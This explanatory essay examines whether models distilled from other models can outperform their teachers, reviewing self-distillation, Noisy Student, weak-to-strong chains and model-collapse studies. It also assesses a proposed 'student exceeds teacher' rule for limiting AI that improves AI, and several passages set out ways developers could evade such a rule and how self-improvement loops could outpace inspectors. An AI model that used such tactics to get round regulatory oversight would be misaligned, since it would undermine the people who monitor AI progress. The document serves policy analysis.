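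Earlier that month, OpenAI had made similar allegations in a letter to a US House committee. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, the letter described Chinese developers combining synthetic data with large-scale data cleaning and reinforcement-style training. If so, their models learned from more than copied answers, and the extra steps resemble those that helped students surpass their teachers in experiments.

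EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* covers an advisory that the agencies published on 8 September. In *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, Ruberry (2026) reported on 30 September that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation.

There are few replies to these claims. Liu (2026) reported in February, in *Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?*, that DeepSeek had not commented publicly on OpenAI's allegations. The Chinese government has rejected the accusations and threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to contain Chinese developers, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Computer Weekly points out that the American companies are themselves accused of training on other people's data without permission. American companies may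 also distill Chinese models. Tom's Hardware cites a newspaper report that Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data.

Anthropic says the Chinese models' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American ones. It has a commercial interest in this claim and uses it to argue for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Its figures for accounts and exchanges show how much text the developers collected but not what training on it achieved. EconoTimes also notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI industry.

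The 16 million exchanges are enough to matter for fine-tuning, since they are about 11 times as many examples as Microsoft used for Phi-4-reasoning. If they were as long as Microsoft's examples, at about 5,900 tokens each, they would total 95 billion tokens, or only about 1% of the text used to pretrain Phi-4.

### The lag behind closed models

Many leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters for anyone to download. If distillation from closed models drives their progress, and students can't surpass their teachers, open models should always be somewhat behind closed ones.

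The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on average. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the gap since January had been four months, or 8 points on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Eight points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI had earlier estimated a gap of three months, or 7 points.

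The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The gap also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs.

If students could not surpass their teachers, the result would be a lag like this. A developer can start copying a closed model only once it is available, and then needs time to collect outputs and train a student. By the time the student is ready, the closed developers have newer models.

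But open models could trail for other reasons. Their developers may have fewer chips, or need a few months to adopt methods that closed developers discovered first. A company that takes the lead may also keep its best model closed, and then the best open models would tend to trail however they were trained.

Epoch's estimate also compares open models with the best closed models, which may not be their teachers. Suppose a developer trains on a closed model that scores 150 and releases a student that scores 153 four months later. If the best closed model scores 161 by then, the student trails it by 8 points despite beating its teacher by 3.

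*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) shows a similar gap on a different index. In June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier, while the closed Claude Fable 5 scored 60. If GLM-5.2 had learned from a model weaker than GPT-5.4, it would have surpassed its teacher and still been 9 points behind the leader. Its rank can't show whether that happened.

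An open model that trained on closed models' outputs and then outscored all of them would be strong evidence against a ceiling. The absence of such a model is weaker evidence for a ceiling, because the other explanations would also account for it.

The table compares the cases in which someone has identified a teacher.

| Student | Named teacher | Claimed win | Losses | Undisclosed or untested | Check on the scores |
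|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | GPT-4o | GPQA and MATH | 11 of 13 tests | GPT-4o's share of the text; result without synthetic text | Microsoft's own test on new contest problems |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | o3-mini | OmniMath and FlenQA; AIME 2025 with many attempts | AIME with single attempts, HMMT, GPQA, programming | Result of reinforcement learning without o3-mini's solutions | Microsoft's repeated runs; some of o3-mini's scores from public leaderboards |
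| Student in *Learning to Learn from Context* | Qwen3.8-2.4T | None needed: LiveCodeBench lead mostly predates distillation | GPQA, general knowledge, abstract puzzles | Little for this comparison, as the baseline is included | Scores come from the researchers, with an AI judge |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax models | Claude, according to Anthropic | None | Open models trail closed ones by about four months on average | Which outputs they trained on, and their effect | Epoch AI measures the lag but not its cause |

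## What happens when the student becomes the next teacher

A student that beats its teacher can label the training data for another student. If every student beat its teacher by one point, ten rounds would add ten points, and a developer could keep improving a model by training on its outputs. If the first gain were one point and each later gain were half the one before, the total would never reach two points. To tell which is happening, it helps to know how the gains change from round to round and what each round adds besides the previous student's outputs.

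### Born-again networks over three rounds

Furlanello and colleagues extended their series of identical networks to three rounds. Each network trained on the previous network's outputs for the same CIFAR-100 photographs. The table shows the percentage of test images misclassified. The last column gives the error when three networks from the series average their predictions.

| Network | Original teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Average of three |
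|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-112-33 | 18.25 | 17.61 | 17.22 | 16.59 | 15.68 |
| DenseNet-90-60 | 17.69 | 16.62 | 16.44 | 16.72 | 15.74 |
| DenseNet-80-80 | 17.16 | 16.26 | 16.30 | 15.50 | 15.14 |
| DenseNet-80-120 | 16.87 | 16.13 | 16.13 | – | 14.90 |

The first round reduced error by 0.84 points on average and the second by 0.13. The third helped two designs and hurt one, reducing error by 0.38 points on average. Furlanello and colleagues call the improvements from further rounds inconsistent but positive, and say the gains level off after a few generations.

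Chance could explain most of the later changes. The smallest teacher's two first-round students differed only in their random seeds, but the 0.66-point gap between them is larger than all but one of the later changes in the table. The better of the two also beat the second-round network in its row.

Averaging several generations helped more than further rounds did, but averaging improves almost any set of accurate networks. The right baseline is an average of the same number of networks trained without a teacher. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* (Cho and Hariharan, 2019) reports this comparison on CIFAR-10 with five generations. The table gives error percentages.

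| Network | One network, labels only | Fifth generation | Average of all generations | Average of as many networks, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet8 | 12.57 | 13.47 | 12.79 | 10.18 |
| ResNet14 | 9.08 | 9.23 | 8.65 | 6.68 |
| WRN16-2 | 6.43 | 6.10 | 5.18 | 4.87 |
| WRN16-2, second method | 6.42 | 5.70 | 5.31 | 5.00 |

Averages of independently trained networks did better than averages of successive generations in every comparison, by 0.3 to 2.6 points. Cho and Hariharan suggest that successive generations make similar mistakes, so averaging cancels fewer of them. The two smallest networks were also worse after five generations than the same designs trained once on labels. *Revisiting Self-Distillation* repeated the comparison with averages of three ResNet18 networks and got the same result. The less its students relied on their teachers, the closer their average came to matching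 that of independent networks.

A network that has improved over several rounds of self-distillation isn't necessarily a better teacher. Cho and Hariharan put a medium-sized network through five rounds, which cut its error from 5.34% to 4.89%. The smaller network it then taught averaged 7.67% error, compared with 7.68% when the teacher had trained only on labels. On ImageNet, one round reduced ResNet18's error from 30.24% to 29.01%, but a second raised it to 29.15%.

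*Knowledge Distillation in Generations* (2018) suggests that accuracy saturates because the teacher's probabilities concentrate on the main category over the generations, gradually turning its soft labels back into hard ones. To counter this, the paper uses a "tolerant" teacher, which leaves more probability on the other categories but is somewhat less accurate itself. Students in such a series often started behind the baseline and overtook it after one to three generations, but their accuracy still tended to level off. Mobahi and colleagues ran more than ten rounds and saw test accuracy eventually fall.

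### Noisy Student's three rounds

Xie and colleagues also used each student as the next teacher, and kept ImageNet's correct labels in the training data in every round.

| Round | Teacher | Student | Pseudo-labelled images per labelled image | Student's accuracy | Gain over teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B7 (85.0%) | L2 | 14 | 87.6% | 2.6 |
| 2 | L2 | L2 | 14 | 88.1% | 0.5 |
| 3 | L2 | L2 | 28 | 88.4% | 0.3 |

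Only the second round isolates the effect of a better teacher, because the student's design and the settings stayed the same. In the first round, the student was also a much larger network. In the third, Xie and colleagues doubled the number of pseudo-labelled images per labelled image, which they found raises accuracy on its own, so the better teacher probably contributed less than 0.3 points in that round.

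Each round removed a smaller share of the remaining mistakes, falling from 17% to 4% to 2.5%, so having fewer mistakes left to correct doesn't fully explain the shrinking gains. The half-point gain in the second round also required a lot of computation, since training one L2 network took six days on 2,048 processor cores.

### A chain of growing students

In weak-to-strong training, a developer can make each new student larger than the last. Burns and colleagues call this bootstrapping. They tested it because of an old proposal for controlling very capable AI, in which people would first align a model slightly more capable than themselves, then use it to help align a more capable one, and so on.

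On chess puzzles, students trained by much smaller teachers had closed almost none of the gap between their teachers' performance and their own ceiling, so Burns and colleagues replaced one large step in model size with three smaller ones. The smallest model labelled puzzles to train a somewhat larger one, which labelled puzzles for a third, which did the same for the largest.

Suppose four models of increasing size would solve 40%, 55%, 70% and 85% of the puzzles after training on correct answers. Suppose also that a student closes 40% of the gap between its teacher's score and its own ceiling when the teacher is one size smaller, but only 5% when the smallest model teaches the largest. If the smallest model teaches the largest directly, the student solves about 42%. If each model instead teaches the next size up, the three students solve 46%, 56% and 67%. Assuming 40% at every step is optimistic,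 because each later student's teacher scores further below that student's ceiling, but the example shows why small steps can help.

In the real experiment, accuracy kept rising with the size of the final student when Burns and colleagues used the chain, but levelled off when they used a single step. Bootstrapping helped only slightly on the language datasets and not at all in reward modelling. They find this unsurprising, because on those tasks students with much smaller teachers recovered at least as large a share of the gap as students with slightly smaller ones, so a large difference in size was not the problem.

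That can't be the whole explanation. If every student recovered 10% of its gap whatever the size of the step, the chain in the example would still end at 48%, compared with 44.5% for the single step. Since reward modelling showed no such gain, the later students probably recovered less than the first, perhaps because their labels contained mistakes that earlier students had copied.

### Language models trained on their own text

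In all these series, the photographs and puzzles were real and the models supplied only the labels. A language model can also write the training text. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, found that models deteriorate when each generation trains on text from the one before. They call this model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses rare kinds of output. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and is often much less varied.

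When each model learns from the previous one's output, diversity shrinks mainly because of sampling. *RAG Collapse* (2026) illustrates this with a die. Suppose someone rolls a fair die ten times and never gets a 2, which happens about 16% of the time. If they reweight the die to match those rolls, it will never show a 2 again. Shumailov and colleagues prove that if each generation learns only from a finite sample of the previous one's output, the models eventually produce a single outcome, even if each learns its sample perfectly. Real models add errors of their own, because they can't represent the data exactly and training doesn't find the best parameters.

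"AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data" describes an experiment that began by fine-tuning OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. The model then read blocks of 64 tokens and wrote the next 64 after each, producing a dataset as large as the original. The next generation was trained on that dataset, and the process was repeated. Over the generations, perplexity on real text worsened from 20 to 28. When a random 10% of the original data stayed in each generation's training set, performance declined only slightly.

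A model can lose rare outputs without becoming less accurate. Zhang and colleagues' chess networks played better when they always chose the most common move, because the rare moves were often mistakes. Perplexity on real text gets worse when a model loses variety, but its score on a test with one right answer per question may not. Repeated training on a model's outputs could therefore raise its test scores for a while as its writing becomes more uniform.

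### Adding generated text instead of replacing the original

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected that most collapse experiments discard the old data in each round, whereas real training sets usually grow. They trained series of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the previous dataset, loss on held-out stories rose with every round. When they added the new stories to the existing data, the loss stayed level or fell.

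A larger dataset slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In a control, each generation trained on as much text as in the growing dataset, but the previous model had written all of it, and loss still rose.

A theoretical result for linear regression gives the same ordering. Each round adds noise, which builds up in full if new data replaces old. If new data joins the old, the batch added in round i makes up only 1/i of the total, so it adds about 1/i² to the squared error. If the model instead generates a fresh dataset i times as large, that round adds about 1/i. The table shows the resulting error relative to that of the first model, and its last column is an upper limit.

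| Rounds | Replace with the same amount | Replace with a growing amount | Add to the original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Grows forever | Grows forever | 1.64 |

The theory guarantees that the error stays bounded, but not that it falls. The language models' loss did sometimes fall, possibly because later models trained for more steps.

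GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are far more capable than the models in the experiment, wrote the original children's stories, so the result doesn't show that text written by people is essential. The important factor seems to have been that the later models kept learning from a source better than themselves.

Adding data worked less well for images. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained networks to generate faces, error still rose each round, though much more slowly than when new data replaced old. The faces kept major differences such as gender but lost details such as glasses. This looks like early collapse by Shumailov and colleagues' definition, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues say it avoids collapse because the error doesn't grow uncontrollably. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a 2025 objection that researchers use the term "collapse" for several distinct failures.

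### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments have mostly looked for ways to slow the decline, using small models:

- *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) put models with 117 million and 360 million parameters through ten rounds and found that detecting machine-written text can prevent collapse.
- *ForTIFAI* (2025) starts from the observation that models tend to generate text they are already confident about. A loss that takes this confidence into account let models tolerate more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to collapse.
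- *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) divided a fixed amount of text among groups of models and found that diversity across the models reduces the damage.
- *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) extends the concern to medicine, with a small model that trained on radiology reports over four generations.

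Theoretical work supports these remedies only in part. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) study a text generator that receives its own past outputs mixed with real examples. They show that methods resembling data cleaning, watermarking and output filtering can work but fail in some cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) concludes that mixing in synthetic data is safe only while its share in each round stays below a limit that depends on the task. By contrast, the model in *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* predicts that successive generations trained on generated data can settle on a stable, structured dataset, though it covers only linear networks.

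Detecting machine-written text and keeping the original data are safeguards based on where text came from. Another safeguard is to check whether answers are correct. Lee and Liang's model improved in one round by training on solutions it had verified itself. Over many rounds, a reliable checker should stop wrong answers from accumulating, but it wouldn't necessarily preserve variety. Problems the model never solves would drop out of the training data, and the method it uses most often to solve the others could crowd out other methods.

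### Which series kept improving

| Series | What each round added besides the previous model's outputs | Change in each round |
|---|---|---|
| Born-again DenseNets | Only new random parameters | Error fell by 0.84 points, then 0.13, then 0.38, on average |
| ResNet18 on ImageNet | Correct labels for the same photographs | Error fell by 1.23 points, then rose by 0.14 |
| Noisy Student | Correct labels; a larger network in round 1; more pseudo-labelled images per batch in round 3 | Accuracy rose by 2.6 points, then 0.5, then 0.3 |
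| Chess chain | A larger pretrained model | Accuracy kept rising |
| Language models, text replaced | Nothing | Loss kept rising |
| Language models, text added | The original text | Loss stayed level or fell |

The chess chain is the only series in which accuracy clearly kept rising, and each student in it already had abilities from its own, larger pretraining run. If the labels mainly elicited those abilities, the gains in accuracy came from computation OpenAI had already used for pretraining.

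The born-again networks improved without any outside input, but most of the reliable gain came in the first round. This fits the theoretical accounts in which self-distillation extracts more from the same data, since later rounds have less left to extract. Noisy Student's second round is an intermediate case, in which the photographs and correct labels stayed the same and better pseudo-labels added half a point.

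No series in the table is long enough to rule out slow growth over dozens of rounds. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* reports a similar limit when models revise their own text without retraining. The models usually stop improving within a few attempts because their feedback on their own work is unreliable.

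## Can a "student exceeds teacher" test separate distillation from capability growth?

Repeatedly training a model on its own outputs usually stops improving it unless each round adds something else. But a regulator who wants to stop AI from improving AI may not be able to wait several rounds, and would like to judge the training from a single student. The student-exceeds-teacher test treats the training as capability growth if the student outscores its teacher, so it needs only two scores. The test is an idea under examination that no rule in force uses, and the closest laws and proposals measure other things.

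### What current rules and proposals measure

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes national laws meant to keep anyone from building it for 20 years. One condition is that no AI improves another AI. According to starship006 (2024), a blogger who criticised the plan, this forbids AIs from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". Developers could still let a coding assistant fix typos or write trivial functions, but could not have a language model train itself by optimizing its parameters. A teacher that writes all of a student's training text arguably has a major role in improving the student, so a strict regulator could ban all distillation.

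ControlAI has also drafted a British law, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which would prohibit developing, deploying or operating superintelligence. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* adds that the law would restrict "precursors" too. Whether a student that beats its teacher counts as a precursor would depend on the law's definition. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the bill as a private member's bill, which very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reports that the government will not support it.

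Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that would limit computation and research. The draft appears on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Article IV would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, and further training of an existing model with more than 10²³. Developers would have to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations in advance to an international agency, which could pause them if it saw worrying capabilities. Runs below 10²² operations would need no approval.

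Under the definitions in If Anyone Builds It's *Article II*, distillation is a training run, and generating training data is one of the "methods used to create frontier models". *Article VIII* requires research that improves those methods to be monitored or banned. Research into better ways of distilling frontier models would therefore be restricted even if every student performed worse than its teacher.

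*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains why MIRI wants both limits. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and nobody would have to report it.

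*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve companies with published policies. The policies METR first studied all used capability thresholds, such as the ability to automate AI research. Anthropic's threshold is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress. The think tank IFP proposes thresholds for specific automated research activities, with incentives for developers that cross one to move resources towards deploying AI or making automated research safer.

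New York came closest to comparing students with teachers in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025. Its original text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defined knowledge distillation as supervised learning that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". Under that text, a model distilled from a frontier model also counted as a frontier model if the computation for its final training run cost more than $5 million.

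That clause had nearly the opposite purpose to a student-exceeds-teacher test. Legislators wanted to regulate students that come close to a frontier teacher, but the test would treat those students as harmless. The definition also left out students as large as their teachers, such as born-again networks, and larger students, such as the final Noisy Student network.

On 27 March 2026, Hochul signed an amended act without the distillation clause (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The new definition covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). The total includes any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, but the text does not mention the computation used to train a teacher. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

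### The case for the test

The test is simple because officials only have to compare two scores. The "major role" rule requires them to judge how much an AI contributed to a piece of research, and starship006 expects any such boundary to be either too strict to implement or too weak to matter. For example, he considers an automatic search for good training settings a trivial function, though its whole purpose is to improve a model. *A Narrow Path* would leave enforcement to national regulators, who are supposed to be independent of political decisions, as *Local detours on a narrow path* explains. Comparing two scores would leave these regulators less discretion, so there would be less to gain by lobbying them.

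Because the test also depends on results, a developer could use AI for every step of training a small, cheap customer-service model without consequences, as long as it was no better than its teacher. Ordinary compression would pass, since compressed models such as DeepSeek-R1's students usually score below their teachers.

A student advances the frontier of AI capability only if it beats every existing model, including its teacher. So if the scores are accurate, a rule that flags every student better than its teacher will catch every student that advances the frontier.

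The rule could use any of three comparisons:

- The teacher version flags a student that scores higher than its teacher.
- The baseline version flags a student that scores higher than its no-teacher baseline.
- The frontier version flags a student that scores higher than the best existing model.

The table applies them to five cases from earlier sections.

| Student | Beats its teacher? | Beats its no-teacher baseline? | Beats the best existing model? |
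|---|---|---|---|
| Born-again DenseNet-112-33 | Yes, 16.95% error against 18.25% | Yes, since the teacher is also the baseline | No, an ordinary larger DenseNet reached 16.87% |
| Final Noisy Student network | Yes, 88.4% accuracy against 88.1% | Yes, 85.5% on labels alone | Yes, it set a record |
| GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher, language tasks | Yes | Often not, if the baseline is GPT-4 with a good prompt | No, GPT-4 did better with correct labels |
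| R1's 32-billion-parameter student, AIME 2024 | No, 72.6% against 79.8% | Yes, 47.0% with reinforcement learning alone | No, R1 itself was better |
| Phi-4 | On 2 of 13 tests | Unknown, since Microsoft published no baseline | Almost certainly not |

All three versions of the test give the same result only for Noisy Student. For Phi-4, the result of the last version is nearly certain because OpenAI had already released o1-preview, an early reasoning model that was much better at mathematics and science.

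The baseline version flags R1's student, an ordinary compressed model of the kind the rule should allow. Developers distil models to get a better small model than they could train otherwise, so the baseline version, used alone, would flag nearly every successful distillation.

### False alarms

According to starship006, the rule against AIs improving AIs is meant to prevent feedback loops too fast for people to supervise and to stop people from using AI to get around safety limits. By that standard, most of the teacher version's flags in the table are false alarms.

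The born-again DenseNet misclassified 130 fewer photographs out of 10,000 than its teacher. Its developers could have got the same improvement from a larger network, and the gains mostly faded after the first round. A regulator could ignore such cases by requiring a minimum lead, for example five percentage points. But a fixed margin is harder to reach on some tests than on others. If the teacher scores 97%, even a student that makes no mistakes leads by only three points.

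GPT-4 beat its GPT-2-level teacher because pretraining had already given it most of the ability. The teacher version of the test would flag such a student after a single training step, or even if training had made it slightly worse. It would also have flagged nearly all of Burns and colleagues' students, although those experiments were meant to help people keep AI under control.

A student can also have an advantage because it is a larger network, which explains most of the lead that Noisy Student networks gained over smaller teachers in a single round. The rule could exempt students larger than their teachers, but a developer could then qualify for the exemption by adding a few parameters to any student. The exemption also wouldn't solve the GPT-4 problem when the student is no larger than its teacher but has had better pretraining.

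The final Noisy Student network is the hardest case to classify. It was the best image classifier of its day, so even the frontier version of the test flags it. But it was also trained with correct labels and extra photographs, and it was much larger than the first teacher. The flag correctly shows that capability grew, but not that AI output caused the growth.

### Misses

Suppose a model scores 20% on a benchmark, then rises to 79% after training on the outputs of a model that scores 80%. The "student exceeds teacher" test would not flag this student, but it would flag another that went from 80% to 81% with the same teacher. The 59-point gain may matter far more, especially if the benchmark measures a dangerous skill. If a score of 75% were enough to help someone build a weapon, the world would now have two dangerous models instead of one, and the second might belong to a less careful developer.

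R1's 32-billion-parameter student is an example of a large gain that the test would miss. So are the models at issue in Anthropic's accusations against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. However much those developers gained from Claude's outputs, the teacher version would not flag their models unless they overtook Claude. The frontier version has the same weakness. Only the baseline version would detect the gain.

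Distillation can also be cheap enough to escape the other kinds of rule. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train R1's students. If the examples averaged 5,900 tokens, as Microsoft's did for Phi-4-reasoning, and the 32-billion-parameter student went through them three times, its training took about

6 × 32 billion × 800,000 × 5,900 × 3 ≈ 2.7 × 10²¹ operations

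This is about a quarter of the computation at which MIRI's draft treaty would require developers to report a run. The treaty would leave groups of up to sixteen H100s, a common AI chip, unmonitored. Article II gives an H100's speed as 990 trillion operations per second, so sixteen of them running at half speed would finish in about four days. At a few dollars per chip-hour, the run would cost thousands of dollars, while the original RAISE Act applied only above $5 million. The estimate leaves out the student's pretraining and the computation R1 needed to write the solutions.

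Whether students can surpass their teachers would matter much more under a treaty like MIRI's. Large training runs would stop, but existing models would remain in use, and developers could still train small students on their outputs. If students can only approach their teachers, they would be limited by the best models available when the treaty begins, but if each generation could overtake the one before, capability would keep growing in runs too small to report. Scher and colleagues regard future methods that make much better use of fine-tuning as a major risk to the agreement, partly because there might be little warning. The frontier version of the test would check for this kind of growth, though inspectors would first have to find the student.

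### Two scores and the role of chance

Suppose that the teacher scores 80% and the student 81%, each on its own 1,000 questions from the same pool. Either score could have been a little higher or lower with different questions. The standard error, the typical size of this chance variation, is for the difference between the scores

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 1,000 + 0.81 × 0.19 / 1,000) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 points. The student's one-point lead is only a little more than half a standard error. If the two models were equally good, the student would still come out at least one point ahead nearly three times in ten. By the usual statistical standard it would need a lead of about 3.5 points. A one-point lead would only meet that standard if each model answered about 12,000 questions.

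Giving both models the same questions makes the comparison more precise, because only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong affect it. If, on a 1,000-question test, the student alone is right on 40 questions and the teacher alone on 30, the student leads by one point with a standard error of about 0.8 points. If the student is a close copy of the teacher and those counts are 12 and 2, the lead is the same but the standard error is about 0.4 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

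Many well-known benchmarks have far fewer than 1,000 questions. AIME has 30 a year, so two models with a true accuracy of about 80% would differ by around 10 points by chance if they were tested on separate sets of 30. Phi-4 beat GPT-4o by 5.5 points on GPQA's 198 questions, with a standard error of 5.0 if the two scores are treated as independent. Both models answered the same questions, so the true uncertainty may be smaller, but the published totals don't show how often the two models' answers differed.

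Students with the same design and teacher can differ between training runs, as the born-again networks did, so a regulator's test result for one student may not apply to others trained the same way. A developer could also train several students and submit one that stays below the limit.

Using more benchmarks also raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose a student and its teacher are equally good at everything, and a regulator compares them on 13 independent tests, flagging the student if it has a statistically significant lead on any of them. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. The usual remedy is to require a larger lead on each test, which makes real improvements harder to detect.

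Requiring statistical significance also gives developers a way around the rule. A developer could train ten generations of students, each scoring one point higher than its teacher. On a 1,000-question test, no single gain would be large enough to flag, but the tenth student would score ten points higher than the first teacher.

### Choosing the teacher and the benchmark

Even with perfectly accurate scores, the teacher version's verdict depends on choices that the rule would have to specify.

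| Choice | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is the teacher | Hinton and colleagues' speech recogniser (60.8%), against one of the ten networks that taught it (58.9%) | The same student, against the average of all ten (61.1%) |
| Which benchmark | Phi-4 on GPQA, 5.5 points ahead of GPT-4o | Phi-4 on SimpleQA, 36.4 points behind |
| How many attempts | R1's 7-billion-parameter student on AIME with a vote over 64 attempts (83.3%), against R1 with single attempts (79.8%) | The same student with single attempts (55.5%) |

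The student and the teacher should clearly get the same number of attempts, but the other choices are harder to make.

A regulator using several benchmarks needs a rule for combining them. Phi-4 would fail if leading GPT-4o on any one benchmark were enough to fail, but it would pass if the rule required a lead on most of them. It would also pass on the average, where it was 8.3 points behind. An average would let a student do much better than its teacher at something dangerous as long as it did worse at trivia. A safety rule should probably apply to each dangerous skill separately, as company thresholds do, even though testing more skills produces more false alarms.

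The average of a group of networks could count as the teacher because the group already existed, so its combined ability was already available. But running ten networks takes ten times as much compute as running one, and people may never have used the combination. A developer who wanted to avoid being flagged would always name the group as the teacher.

Developers could also mix in a few outputs from a much stronger model and call that model the teacher. If a student learned almost everything from a model that scores 70%, but 1% of its training text came from one that scores 90%, it could reach 89% without being flagged. Legislators could define the teacher as the model that produced most of the data, but then a developer could split the data generation among many models. If the teacher were instead the strongest model that contributed any data, nearly every language model would have one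 of the best existing models as its teacher, because ordinary web pages now contain text from many AI systems. The teacher version would then be almost the same as the frontier version.

Reinforcement learning may not have a teacher at all, because the model learns from its own checked solutions. If the model's earlier version counts as the teacher, the test flags every successful run. If there is no teacher, the test doesn't apply to the method that DeepSeek used to make R1 better than its base model.

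### Repairs and their costs

The simplest fix is to require a no-teacher baseline and flag only students that beat both the baseline and their teacher. Applied to the table, this rule would not flag R1's student, which was worse than its teacher. Often, it would not flag GPT-4, which could do as well without the weak labels. It would still flag the born-again network and Noisy Student, and it would not settle the case of Phi-4.

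The test requires a second training run, which can be very expensive for a large model. A treaty that restricts training would have to permit this extra run to determine whether the first one was allowed. The rule would also need to set the baseline's budget, because a weak baseline, like the one in Hinton and colleagues' digit experiment, exaggerates the teacher's contribution. A developer trying to avoid a flag would spend heavily on the baseline. Busbridge and colleagues found that, with enough data and computation, ordinary training does at least as well as distillation, so a developer with an unlimited budget could make nearly any student pass.

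Some students may have no useful baseline. Microsoft built Phi-4's whole training mixture around synthetic text. If it removed that text, it would have to choose a replacement, and the result would depend on that choice as much as on the teacher.

Comparing students with the frontier avoids the second run and removes the false alarms for born-again networks and GPT-4. But the regulator would need to know the scores of the best models, including unreleased ones that companies use internally, and those scores change over time. The rule would also let any number of students match today's best model, so it would do nothing about the spread of dangerous abilities.

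The frontier version barely tests for distillation, because it flags a model for being the best whether or not AI output made it the best. Leading developers routinely train on their own models' outputs, so nearly every new record holder would qualify. A government that wanted to stop all progress could accept that, but others could set capability thresholds directly, without mentioning teachers. New York's amended act requires large developers to publish how they define and assess such thresholds for catastrophic risk.

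Regulators could instead count the outside inputs, meaning everything the student received from sources other than the teacher, such as correct answers, new photographs, human-written text and a larger pretraining run. If a student improved a great deal with few outside inputs, AI output would be the likely cause. The previous section's table of training series is a crude version of this count.

Such accounting requires detailed records that companies rarely publish, such as GPT-4o's share of Phi-4's training text. There is also no common unit for adding photographs, correct answers and computation. Computation is the easiest of these to measure, which may be why MIRI and New York both rely on it. A regulator could add the teacher's computation to the student's, but then a tiny model with a frontier teacher would be counted as using all of the teacher's computation, and ordinary compression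 would no longer pass.

Counting inputs could also cause false alarm or false reassurance. Born-again networks could look alarming because they are the purest case of a model improving on its own output, with no outside input except a new random start, yet they are harmless. A program that checks mathematical proofs or runs computer code could look reassuring because it is a small input. But it can judge new solutions indefinitely without human work, so it could support far more growth than its size suggests.

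The last way to fix the test is to track gains over several rounds, which comes closest to the original worry. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* describes recursive self-improvement as a compounding loop in which an AI system makes itself meaningfully more capable, then uses the improved version to make further improvements. A student that beats its teacher is at most one round of that loop.

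Suppose two developers each train a series of students. The first three gains are 4, 2 and 1 points in one series and 1, 1.5 and 2.25 in the other. The teacher version of the test, which compares each student with its immediate teacher, flags all six students. After three rounds the first series is ahead, with 7 points in total against 4.75. If both patterns continued for eight rounds, the first would have gained about 8 points and the second about 49. Only the second is compounding, which this test cannot detect. Born-again networks and Noisy Student both looked more like the first series.

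Tracking also solves the problem of many small steps, because the regulator can compare the latest student with the original teacher. But the early rounds, when a warning would be most useful, are the hardest to interpret, because a test of 1,000 questions is far too small to distinguish a gain of 1 point from a gain of 1.5. A developer could also disguise a series by switching teachers or starting again from a new pretrained model. And if each round took only a few days, the loop could run many times before an inspector finished examining the first three students.

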